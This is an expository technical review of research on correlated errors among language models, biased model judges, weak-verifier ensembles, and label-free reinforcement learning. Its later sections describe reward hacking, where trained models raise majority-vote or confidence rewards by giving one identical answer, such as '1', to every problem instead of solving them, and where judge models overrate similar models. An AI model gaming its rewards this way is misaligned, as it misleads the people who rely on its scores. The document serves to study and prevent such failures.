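Language models learn from overlapping text, so it is doubtful that their errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

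| Leaderboard | Same wrong option, average pair | Expected if wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Comparison with the random baseline overstates the evidence that models copy one another, because some wrong options are tempting to anybody. The cause doesn't matter for the estimators, however, because a tempting wrong option makes the models' errors dependent, just as shared training data does.

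Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Some similarities had no known explanation. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a connection between them.

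Choosing judges from different companies is therefore no guarantee of independence, and it becomes less of one as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

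For example, two models with 70% accuracy on four-option questions are expected to agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to each other, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

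This measure can't correct the estimates on unlabelled problems, because the expected agreement depends on the models' accuracies, which are unknown. We would have to measure similarity on other problems that have an answer key and assume the result also holds for the unlabelled ones.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tests newer models on a task without correct answers. Eighteen models ranked the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and the researchers compared the models' choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. They subtracted the overlap expected from the position and length of the chosen sentences, so a score of zero means no agreement beyond what those two factors predict. The median pair of models scored 0.093, and two readers scored 0.040. Pairs of models from 2024 scored 0.056 and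 pairs from 2026 scored 0.178, though the newer models were often larger too. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, agreed with each other about twice as much as the older GPT-4o agreed with itself when asked again.

These are shared preferences rather than shared errors, but they resemble the popular belief in the earlier example. Agreement between models and readers also rose with newer models, then levelled off at about the level of agreement between two readers, while agreement between models kept rising. Someone who had only the models' choices would see growing consensus but could not tell that agreement with people had stopped growing.

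### When one model's answers serve as the key

Shared errors also distort a common shortcut, in which one strong model's answers replace the answer key and other models are marked by whether they match. The score then differs from true accuracy by a simple amount:

agreement − accuracy = share of cases with the same wrong answer − share of cases where the marked model is right and the judge is wrong

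A model's rate of agreement with a judge equals its accuracy if, on the cases the judge gets wrong, the model repeats the judge's answer as often as it answers correctly. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives a version of this for yes/no labels and shows that the judge doesn't need to be accurate. In its example, a model and its judge are each right on two of four cases. They share one mistake, and the model is right where the judge makes its other mistake, so agreement and accuracy are both 50%.

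This balance is unlikely to hold for all the models on a leaderboard. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges in this way and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for models from its own company. Weaker models repeated many of the judge's wrong answers and got credit for them. Models stronger than the judge scored too low because they lost credit wherever they were right and the judge was wrong.

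Goel and colleagues found a related bias when judges assessed free-text answers using their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% against 41%. All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

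### Combining weak verifiers

Estimated error rates can still be useful for weighting verdicts. For example, the judge with 90% accuracy might accept a response that the judges with 80% and 70% accuracy reject. The majority is then two to one against the response. If correct and wrong responses are equally common, multiplying the odds from each verdict gives 9 × 1/4 × 3/7 = 27/28, so the response has about a 49% chance of being correct.

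Saad-Falcon and colleagues apply this idea in Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect verifiers. Some are language models asked for a verdict, and others are reward models, which are trained to score responses. Weaver turns their scores into yes/no verdicts and discards the least useful verifiers. It uses how often pairs of verifiers agree to estimate how often each one accepts correct responses and how often it accepts wrong ones. It then calculates the probability that each response is correct and selects the one most likely to be correct. The calculation assumes that verifiers' verdicts are independent once we know whether a response is correct.

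In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver could use 33 verifiers.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Average score of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection (pass@100) | 91.9% |

Part of Weaver's improvement over the average score comes from having more verifiers rather than better weights. In a separate comparison, weights learned from the full answer key improved on a plain average by up to 11.2 points.

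Weaver still needs a few labels. It uses a labelled 1% of the questions, or about five to ten of them, to estimate the share of correct responses, which is the solver's accuracy. It therefore takes as an input one of the two numbers we want to recover. These labels are far too few to learn the weights directly. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried this, accuracy was about 20% lower on average than with weights learned from the full key.

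The good results don't show that the verifiers were independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that adding verifiers helped less and less, partly because they share biases on hard examples. If two verifiers share their mistakes, counting both makes the calculated probabilities too extreme, but the order of the responses may stay the same. Choosing a response can then still work, because it only requires the best one to rank first. An estimate of accuracy depends on the probabilities themselves, so it can be wrong even when the order is right.

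Uneven difficulty is also a problem for Weaver's assumption. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explored a version that groups questions by their ratio of correct to incorrect responses and estimates the verifiers' error rates separately for each group. This addresses the problem in the example with easy and hard questions, but computing the ratio requires knowing which responses are correct.

### Three comparisons from 2026

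Three recent papers checked plain agreement between models against reference answers in very different tasks. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026), models read eye charts. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026), models inferred people's race, religious sect or caste from their names. In *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026), models labeled Nepali YouTube comments about migration.

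| Study | What was compared | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasif and colleagues | Eight combinations of model and mode | Match with the majority answer | Correlation of 0.998 with accuracy |
| Dasanaike | Eight groups of people, same three models | Average agreement between two models | Rank correlation of 0.98 with accuracy |
| Nyachhyon and colleagues | Three ways of asking the same three models | Agreement beyond chance | Highest agreement did not give the best labels |

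The eye charts show the letter E turned in one of four directions. Wasif and colleagues tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, each in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode. GPT's fast mode matched the majority answer on 97.2% of the letters and was right on 97.0%, while Gemini's fast mode matched it on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%. Grok's fast mode matched it on 67.7% and was right on 64.1%, so when the majority was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer somewhat more often than the right one.

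Agreement between models helped estimate accuracy here because the models tended to make different mistakes. Claude mostly misread letters as pointing down, while Gemini and Grok mostly misread them as pointing right. A single model's consistency did not indicate its accuracy. On charts where all the letters pointed the same way, Gemini's fast mode gave one direction for the whole chart in 96% of trials, even though its accuracy was low.

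The correlation of 0.998 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination helped form the majority it was compared with, which Wasif and colleagues say slightly inflates the match. The test also had only six charts of this kind, and on four of them all 61 letters were identical. If most combinations had misread one of those four charts in the same way, the majority would have been wrong on all 61 letters.

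Dasanaike's comparison tests whether agreement can show which tasks a set of models does well. The same three models classified names from four US states, a set of US officials, Lebanon and two Indian states. Ranking these eight settings by agreement gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that Lebanon (58.5% agreement, 48.3% accuracy) and the Indian state of Bihar (46.6% agreement, 58.2% accuracy) were reversed.

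Agreement did much worse as an estimate of accuracy. It was too high in six of the eight settings and too low in the other two. In South Carolina, two models agreed on 84.9% of people on average, but average accuracy was 70.8%. Two models can't both be right more often than each is right individually, so an average pair must have given the same wrong answer for at least 14% of people. The models were wrong for 29% of people on average, so they shared at least roughly half of their mistakes. Dasanaike recommends using agreement as an early sign of whether a task is feasible, and these results support that use better than using it as a score.

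In *NepPlural*, agreement between models depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the labels. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled four attributes of each comment's writer, including their stance on migration and their main motive. Three native speakers independently labelled 300 of the comments. The table gives the models' agreement with each other as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. It gives their match with the native speakers as a macro-F1 score, which averages over the categories and counts both missed and false labels.

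| How the models labelled comments | Agreement between models | Majority label's match with native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| In batches, all attributes required | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| One at a time, all attributes required | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One at a time, could answer "no persona" | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The native speakers' agreement with one another was 0.55, so the second method would have passed a check that compared the models with people on agreement alone. But the native speakers found that 39% of the comments expressed no view on migration. The instructions required the models to assign a view anyway, and the models tended to choose the same one. The models' labels were good on comments that expressed a view.

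When the models were allowed to answer "no persona", they agreed with each other slightly less but matched the native speakers much better. They still shared some mistakes. For example, all three labelled a commenter as in favour of migration who had only asked how much a person could really save abroad.

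## Why does a label-free measure stop tracking accuracy once a model is trained on it?

When Wasif and colleagues compared models' readings of eye charts, agreement was informative partly because nobody had trained the models to agree. But training a model on its own agreement rate reinforces any change that makes its responses match more often. The reward rises equally whether the model makes fewer mistakes or makes the same mistake every time.

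Shafayat and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a model that gives the same response to every problem gets the highest possible majority-vote reward. If it answered 1 to all four problems in the example, its agreement rate would be 1, but its accuracy would be 0 unless 1 was the correct answer to any of them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing the task that the reward stands for. Collapse is the stage of training when the label-free reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

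### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that training a model on its own outputs can't create information the model doesn't already have. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* proposes that such self-training can still improve the model by bringing out "hidden knowledge". A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding its most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known. The model may therefore give a good response a higher probability than any other, yet rarely produce it.

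The paper calls the process sharpening. It moves probability onto responses with a high self-reward, a score computed from the model alone, such as the response's log-probability. A fully sharpened model would almost always give the original model's most likely response. If training rewards log-probability and penalizes departures from the original model with strength β, the ideal result raises every original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to 1. With β = 1, this squares the probabilities before rescaling, so three responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up with about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

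Sharpening by sampling works only if the model produces its most likely response often enough. The paper measures this by coverage, the average across problems of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely response. If that probability is 0.01 on every problem, coverage is 100. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to coverage, and the paper proves that in the worst case no method based on sampling responses and evaluating their likelihoods can avoid this.

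These results show when training reaches the most likely response. The paper explicitly makes a separate assumption that this response is correct. It also computes the self-reward from the original model, so the target stays fixed during training. Most label-free reinforcement learning recomputes the reward from the current model, so each update changes both the responses and how they are scored.

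### How a majority grows

He and colleagues analyse this second case for the majority-vote reward. Suppose a share p of a model's responses to a problem ends in the majority answer. In the ideal solution for one round of training, the probability of each majority response is multiplied by e^(1/β), and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

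Here β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the model as it was at the start of the round. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer with probability 0.60 rises to 0.80 after one round, 0.92 after two and 0.97 after three, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The theorem in the paper's main text assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises in every round. Under these assumptions, that probability converges to 1, and the remaining probability shrinks geometrically, by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. With β = 1, this factor is 0.37. In the example, the remaining probability goes from 0.40 to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03. The factor is 0.49 in the first round and approaches 0.37 later.

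This rate applies only if every round reaches the ideal solution, but actual training makes one partial update before sampling again. If each update covers a fraction η of the distance to that solution, the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a factor of 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)) per round. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.94, so halving the remaining probability takes about eleven rounds instead of less than one.

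For partial updates, the assumptions in the main text don't guarantee convergence to 1. For example, a probability that starts at 0.60 and rises by 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on increases in every round but never passes 0.80. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger assumption that η never falls below some positive minimum, which does guarantee convergence, though at the slower rate.

The theorem also assumes that the penalty's reference model is updated as training proceeds. If the reference were always the original model, then with β = 1 the optimal probability for a majority answer that started at 0.60 would be 0.80, and further training would not raise it. By default, He and colleagues trained with no penalty, so the theorem describes the direction of these runs better than their speed.

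As predicted, training a model on single problems strengthened the initial majority answer. Each step used 1,024 responses to make the vote stable. On four problems, the majority answer started with only 7–15% of the responses, never changed during training, and had 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

The proof covers only majority voting. The paper sketches a similar argument for rewards based on the probability of a response, in which likelier responses get higher rewards and so become likelier still. The sketch doesn't apply to self-certainty, because a likelier response doesn't always have higher self-certainty. The abstract's claim that all such methods converge towards sharpening is therefore partly empirical.

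### What sharpening does to the four problems

The formula applies to the earlier example if the shares in the table are the true probabilities and each vote uses enough samples to find the most common answer. The following values are for β = 1 and ideal updates.

| Round | Agreement rate | Solver accuracy | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.575 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
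| 2 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Agreement rises by 0.425 and accuracy by 0.10. The model now always answers A and B correctly, no longer answers C correctly, and always gives the same wrong answer to D. Its pass@10 falls from 0.75 to 0.50 because all ten samples for each problem now give the same answer.

Training has taught the model to give the majority answer, so a single response now has an accuracy of 0.50, the same as majority voting had before training, and the generation-verification gap for voting has fallen from 0.10 to zero. More training on these problems can't help, because every response gets the same reward.

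Sharpening therefore explains why agreement stops tracking accuracy, but it doesn't alone explain why accuracy would fall below its starting level. If training on one problem didn't affect the others, average accuracy would end at the accuracy of the original majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single response. But a network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one can change the answers to others. If a model learns to answer 1 to every problem, its majority answers have changed, which the theorem assumes can't happen.

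In one test, He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards by majority vote and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on three sets of competition problems dropped to zero. They treat this as confirmation that training can reach the endpoint in their formula. But a model that had only settled on its original majority answers to the training problems would have no obvious reason to fail every new problem. A general breakdown of the model explains the result at least as well, and the reward could reach 1.0 in either case.

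### Training until accuracy falls

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 responses to each. Accuracy on three other sets of problems rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. One pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps, so accuracy peaked before the model had trained on every problem once.

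At the same point, the majority-vote reward jumped, and so did the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. After 1,200 steps, the model gave 1 as its final answer to every problem, along with unrelated words and symbols. Its response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. The text before the answer was close to random, so token entropy was high even though agreement was almost perfect. A confidence signal would therefore have detected this failure.

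The outcome depended on the training problems. On MATH, accuracy fell only after more than two passes through 12,000 problems, and on 919 older AIME problems it didn't fall in ten passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO and remained stable on MATH. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that harder problems speed up collapse because it is easier for the model to become consistent than to learn to solve them.

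He and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, and tried to prevent the fall by changing the training settings. Making many small updates on old samples caused collapse within 20 steps. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for a full pass through the data. More responses make each vote more reliable, but here they also strengthened the push towards the majority answer. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

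### Each signal fails in its own way

The same paper compares majority voting with four confidence signals, each with its own tuned settings. The type of failure depended on how the model could raise the signal without solving more problems.

| Label-free reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
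| Sequence probability | Very short responses |
| Average log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Negative token entropy | Repetitive text |

Sequence probability favours short responses, and averages over tokens favour repetition, as Sun and colleagues suspected of their per-token selection rule.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested confidence signals as rewards for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. They measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems with unit tests. With negative token entropy as the reward, accuracy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps and then declined. With self-certainty, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200. With unit tests as the reward, accuracy reached 15.4% at step 100 and did not collapse.

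When the model was trained on any of the four confidence signals tested, its average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. By then, the model mostly wrote its program without reasoning first. But the paper's appendix describes runs with the same number of responses per problem in which three of the signals led to outputs of about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit. Because response length can move in either direction, it is an unreliable warning sign on its own.

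Jin and colleagues also checked whether confidence still separated correct programs from wrong ones. After 105 steps of training on self-certainty, the model had become more confident in both, and their confidence scores overlapped more than in a model trained on unit tests. Training had therefore weakened the relationship between confidence and correctness that was supposed to make confidence a useful reward. Because they pooled responses to different problems, the comparison doesn't show how well confidence would rank responses to the same problem.

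Another comparison suggests that the signals added little in the first place. With a longer response limit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 15.2% accuracy on LiveCodeBench when trained with random rewards and 14.5% when trained with the best confidence signal.

The one clear exception was Qwen3-4B, which reached 41.5% with self-certainty and 34.6% with unit tests. The advantage lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the two scores were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can avoid severe collapse. Size alone doesn't explain the exception, because a 7-billion-parameter coding model did collapse, and in He and colleagues' experiments with majority voting, Qwen3-4B became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The run may also have been too short to show a later decline.

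Jin and colleagues did not test majority voting, because two programs can do the same thing and look completely different. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gets around this by running the programs. Before training, the model writes varied test inputs for each problem. The method then compares candidate programs' outputs on those inputs, without needing to know the correct outputs. But programs that share a mistake still agree, and so do programs that ignore the input and always print the same thing, so a model can raise this reward too without solving the problem.

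### Training on one problem, or a few

He and colleagues tested whether label-free training corrects mistakes by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, with average log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes over each problem, the model's greedy-decoded answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model had become more certain of its original answer. The outcome depended mainly on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

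The researchers then trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training data still changed from wrong to right. Both had also improved in the first experiment, so the researchers already knew that the model's confidence favored the right answer on them. The result suggests that training on one problem makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favors on other problems, which helps when those answers are right and would presumably hurt when they are wrong.

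This influence between problems may explain why the size of the training set matters. He et al. trained on samples of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO, each for 600 steps, with the majority-vote reward. Training remained stable on the sets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on those of 512 or more. When they repeated the runs for the three smallest sizes with different random samples, training never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

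A small training set soon stops supplying a training signal because the model's responses to each problem come to agree. Shafayat and colleagues give this explanation for a run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, in which the model settled on one answer to almost every problem and accuracy remained high. With a large set, the model keeps meeting new problems on which its responses still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards consistency. This fits He and colleagues' runs, in which the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

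Training can be stable without teaching the model correct answers. He and colleagues also selected 32 problems on which the majority of 64 responses was wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was still wrong on every one of them, yet accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. The improvement can't have come from the answers themselves, and the training reward alone would have shown the same rise in agreement as with correct answers.

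The limit of 128 problems is unlikely to hold for every model and task. Shafayat and colleagues trained on 919 AIME problems without collapse. When Jin and colleagues trained on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, collapse came later than with the larger set, but accuracy on those same problems still fell from 16% to 10% under self-certainty.

### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues suggest that the time a model takes to collapse under label-free training might predict how much it would gain from training on reference answers, because models with better initial preferences should take longer to collapse. They define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy, the share of label-free rewards that match the reward a reference answer would have given, drops below 1%.

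Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from training on reference answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven runs needed 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. In these runs, three models collapsed at steps 14, 19 and 22, and the other four at steps 112, 128, 172 and 195. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between these two groups, and it is less clear that the measure can rank models within a group.

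The definition of the Model Collapse Step relies on reference answers, although He and colleagues state that it needs none. The training doesn't use them, but the formula for reward accuracy in their appendix compares the majority-vote reward of each response with the reward from the correct answer. At 32 problems per step, which they use to calculate the cost, the longest run would use 6,240 reference answers. Marking a small sample would probably be enough, because a fall in reward accuracy to almost zero is easy to detect, but that would still require some reference answers.

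A reward accuracy below the 1% threshold also indicates something more severe than sharpening. If the vote is right, every reward is correct. If it is wrong, the only correct rewards are the 0s given to wrong responses outside the majority. In the four-problem example, reward accuracy is therefore 1 on A and B, 0.1 on C and 0.6 on D, which averages 0.675. At the limit of sharpening, it is 1 on A and B and 0 on C and D, which averages 0.50. It can fall below 1% only if the vote is wrong on nearly every problem. He and colleagues write that their theorem explains why the measure works, but sharpening alone would leave most useful models far above the threshold.

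The first step at which the agreement rate comes close to 1 might serve as a label-free substitute for reward accuracy, but only with a large and difficult training set. In the Qwen family, the agreement rate of the base and instruction-tuned models reached 1.0 by step 180, while that of the more stable models remained between 0.3 and 0.6. However, agreement also came close to 1 on the set of 32 problems, without any collapse. On a large and difficult set, a model that is still solving the problems is unlikely to reach nearly complete agreement. The substitute would also need to be tested separately against the gains from reference answers.

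### Preventing collapse, with and without labels

Several of the remedies need no reference answers during training, though researchers used reference answers to find out whether they worked.

| Remedy | Needs reference answers? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when accuracy on held-out problems peaks | Yes | Kept accuracy close to its peak |
| Train on the easiest third, chosen by accuracy | Yes | No collapse in three passes |
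| Train on the third with the highest agreement | No | No collapse in three passes |
| Take pseudo-labels from the original model only | No | Stable, with similar accuracy |
| Train on 128 problems or fewer | No | Stable for 600 steps |
| Add a KL penalty | No | Mostly a short delay |

Shafayat and colleagues tested early stopping with 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems with known answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled set from almost any source would have been enough to choose when to stop. Stopping too late can do lasting damage. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to unit tests at step 50, the model reached 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from using unit tests throughout. When they switched at step 105, it reached only 12.0% after 40 more steps. With two of the other signals, a late switch lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage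 point.

Without labels, a sudden rise in agreement or KL divergence could be used to detect collapse. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, both rose as accuracy fell, so they would have revealed the collapse only once it was under way. Counting how many different problems receive the same final answer could also help. This would catch a model that always answers 1, but not one that has settled on a different wrong answer to each problem.

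Selecting problems by agreement worked about as well as selecting them by accuracy. On the third of the problems selected by accuracy, the majority-vote reward quickly settled at about 0.9, so further training could raise it only a little. Shafayat and colleagues think this is probably why the model didn't collapse, and they note that it might still collapse with longer training. Selecting by agreement can keep the wrong problems. In the four-problem example, keeping the two with the highest agreement would select A and C and drop B, even though the majority answer on B is correct.

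Taking pseudo-labels from the original model keeps the training target fixed. A model that answers 1 to everything no longer gets a high reward, because its answers don't match the stored ones. The stored answers can still be wrong, so on the four problems this method would reach the same 0.50 accuracy as ideal sharpening. Training can also still fail with fixed labels, as the run with 1,024 updates on old samples shows. Shafayat and colleagues fixed the labels but kept sampling new responses, which may be why their model remained stable.

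## How close does training on self-made labels come to training on reference answers?

Shafayat and colleagues' remedies can keep training stable, but they don't explain why training on majority votes often works as well as it does. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a single problem, the majority-vote reward contains no more information about correctness than the responses do. If training only made the model more likely to give its original majority answer to each problem, majority-vote accuracy would stay the same.

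Training a model on its own majority votes can raise its accuracy considerably. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. The accuracy of a vote among 64 responses rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, and single responses became more accurate than the vote had been before training. When they trained the same model on the correct answers to the same problems, its accuracy followed almost the same curve.

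Zuo and colleagues explain part of this by "lucky hits", where a response gets the correct reward even though the pseudo-label is wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong responses differed from the majority answer and correctly got 0. Giving every response a reward of 0 would have been right almost as often, about 87% of the time, because the model solved only about 13% of these problems at the start, but it would have taught the model nothing. The wrong rewards also have a large effect on training. The most common answer came from only 16.6% of responses, and at that rate, a response that matches it gets a normalised reward of 2.24, while each of the others gets −0.45.

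### One wrong label among many

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect of wrong pseudo-labels should be judged over a whole batch of problems, not one problem at a time. Each response has a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more likely. A training step weights these gradients by the rewards, sums them over the batch, and moves the parameters in the resulting direction. A wrong pseudo-label affects the model only through its contribution to this sum.

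In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, on all three models tested. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a step along a problem's own gradient changed the output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient.

In one training batch, Wilson and colleagues also examined 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong. They estimate that the update from the votes still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them. If the model trained on problem C alone, the vote would make the correct answer less likely, but in a batch of 256 problems, the effect on C depends mostly on the other 255.

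Wrong labels can still do harm if they push the parameters in the same direction, as they do when the vote favours short responses on different problems. If the vote wrongly favours 96 on one problem and 12 on another, the two errors push in largely unrelated directions and tend to cancel.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues split the update from the votes into two parts:

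G_vote = (1 − β) × G_ref + E

G_ref is the update that reference answers would have produced from the same responses, and E is perpendicular to it. The shrinkage, β, is the share of the reference update that is missing from the update the votes produce, and it has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_ref, and it measures how far the votes move the model away from the direction of the reference update.

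If the pseudo-label is wrong on a share ε of the B problems in a batch, then

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here s_e is the typical size of the perpendicular error on a wrongly labelled problem, and s_g is the typical size of a problem's reference gradient. The alignment ρ_e is the average similarity in direction between the errors on two problems. It is 0 if the directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The alignment ρ_g is the same measure for the reference gradients.

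Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the two sizes are equal and ρ_g is 0.02. The misdirection is then as follows.

| Problems in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

As the batch grows, misdirection approaches zero if the errors are unrelated, whatever the error rate, but approaches ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g) if they are shared. In this example that limit is 0.67, which without shrinkage is an angle of about 34 degrees between the two updates.

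Wang and colleagues get a less encouraging result for a related training method. Their upper bound on the trained model's error includes the share of problems where the majority answer is wrong, and sampling more responses doesn't remove this term. The two results are compatible because an upper bound must cover the case where every wrong label does harm, while Wilson and colleagues show when the effects of wrong labels cancel out.

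### Comparing the updates on five models

Wilson and colleagues compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two updates from different problems never match exactly, even if both use reference answers, because most of a problem's gradient is specific to that problem. To correct for this, the researchers split the problems into two halves and calculated three cosines:

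- X, between the vote update on one half and the reference update on the other
- Y, between the reference updates on the two halves
- Z, between the vote updates on the two halves

The corrected cosine, X / √(YZ), estimates how well the two updates would agree over an unlimited number of problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it is about 1, although X was only 0.40, because Y and Z were also low, at 0.44 and 0.36.

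The estimated cosine was between 0.99 and 1.02 on all five models, three Qwen and two Llama. (An estimate can exceed 1, although a true cosine can't.) The estimates are less certain for the Llama models, where the 95% intervals extend down to 0.92 and 0.94.

The main comparison leaves out problems whose responses are all correct or all wrong, because reference answers give no training signal there. This excludes problems like D, where the vote still pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included every problem in a batch of 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still consistent with 1. But misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75, implying that the uncorrected cosine for that batch fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

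Some of the agreement may also have little to do with reasoning. Both rewards give 0 to a response without a readable final answer, and a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses lacked one at the first training step. Learning to finish with a readable answer would move the parameters the same way under either reward, and the cosine can't distinguish this from learning to solve problems.

### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

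To test whether shared errors matter more than frequent ones, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the rewards from reference answers in two ways. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. If 20% are flipped, a correct response gets 0.8 on average and a wrong one gets 0.2, so the average difference falls from 1 to 0.6. This shrinks the expected update by 40% but leaves its direction unchanged. In the other, they flipped the same number by a rule, penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones.

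The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, together with several other rewards computed on the same responses.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| 10% flipped by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Match with a randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |
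| Match with the answer of highest self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Score from a learned reward model | Not defined | 0.982 |
| Response length | Not defined | −0.415 |

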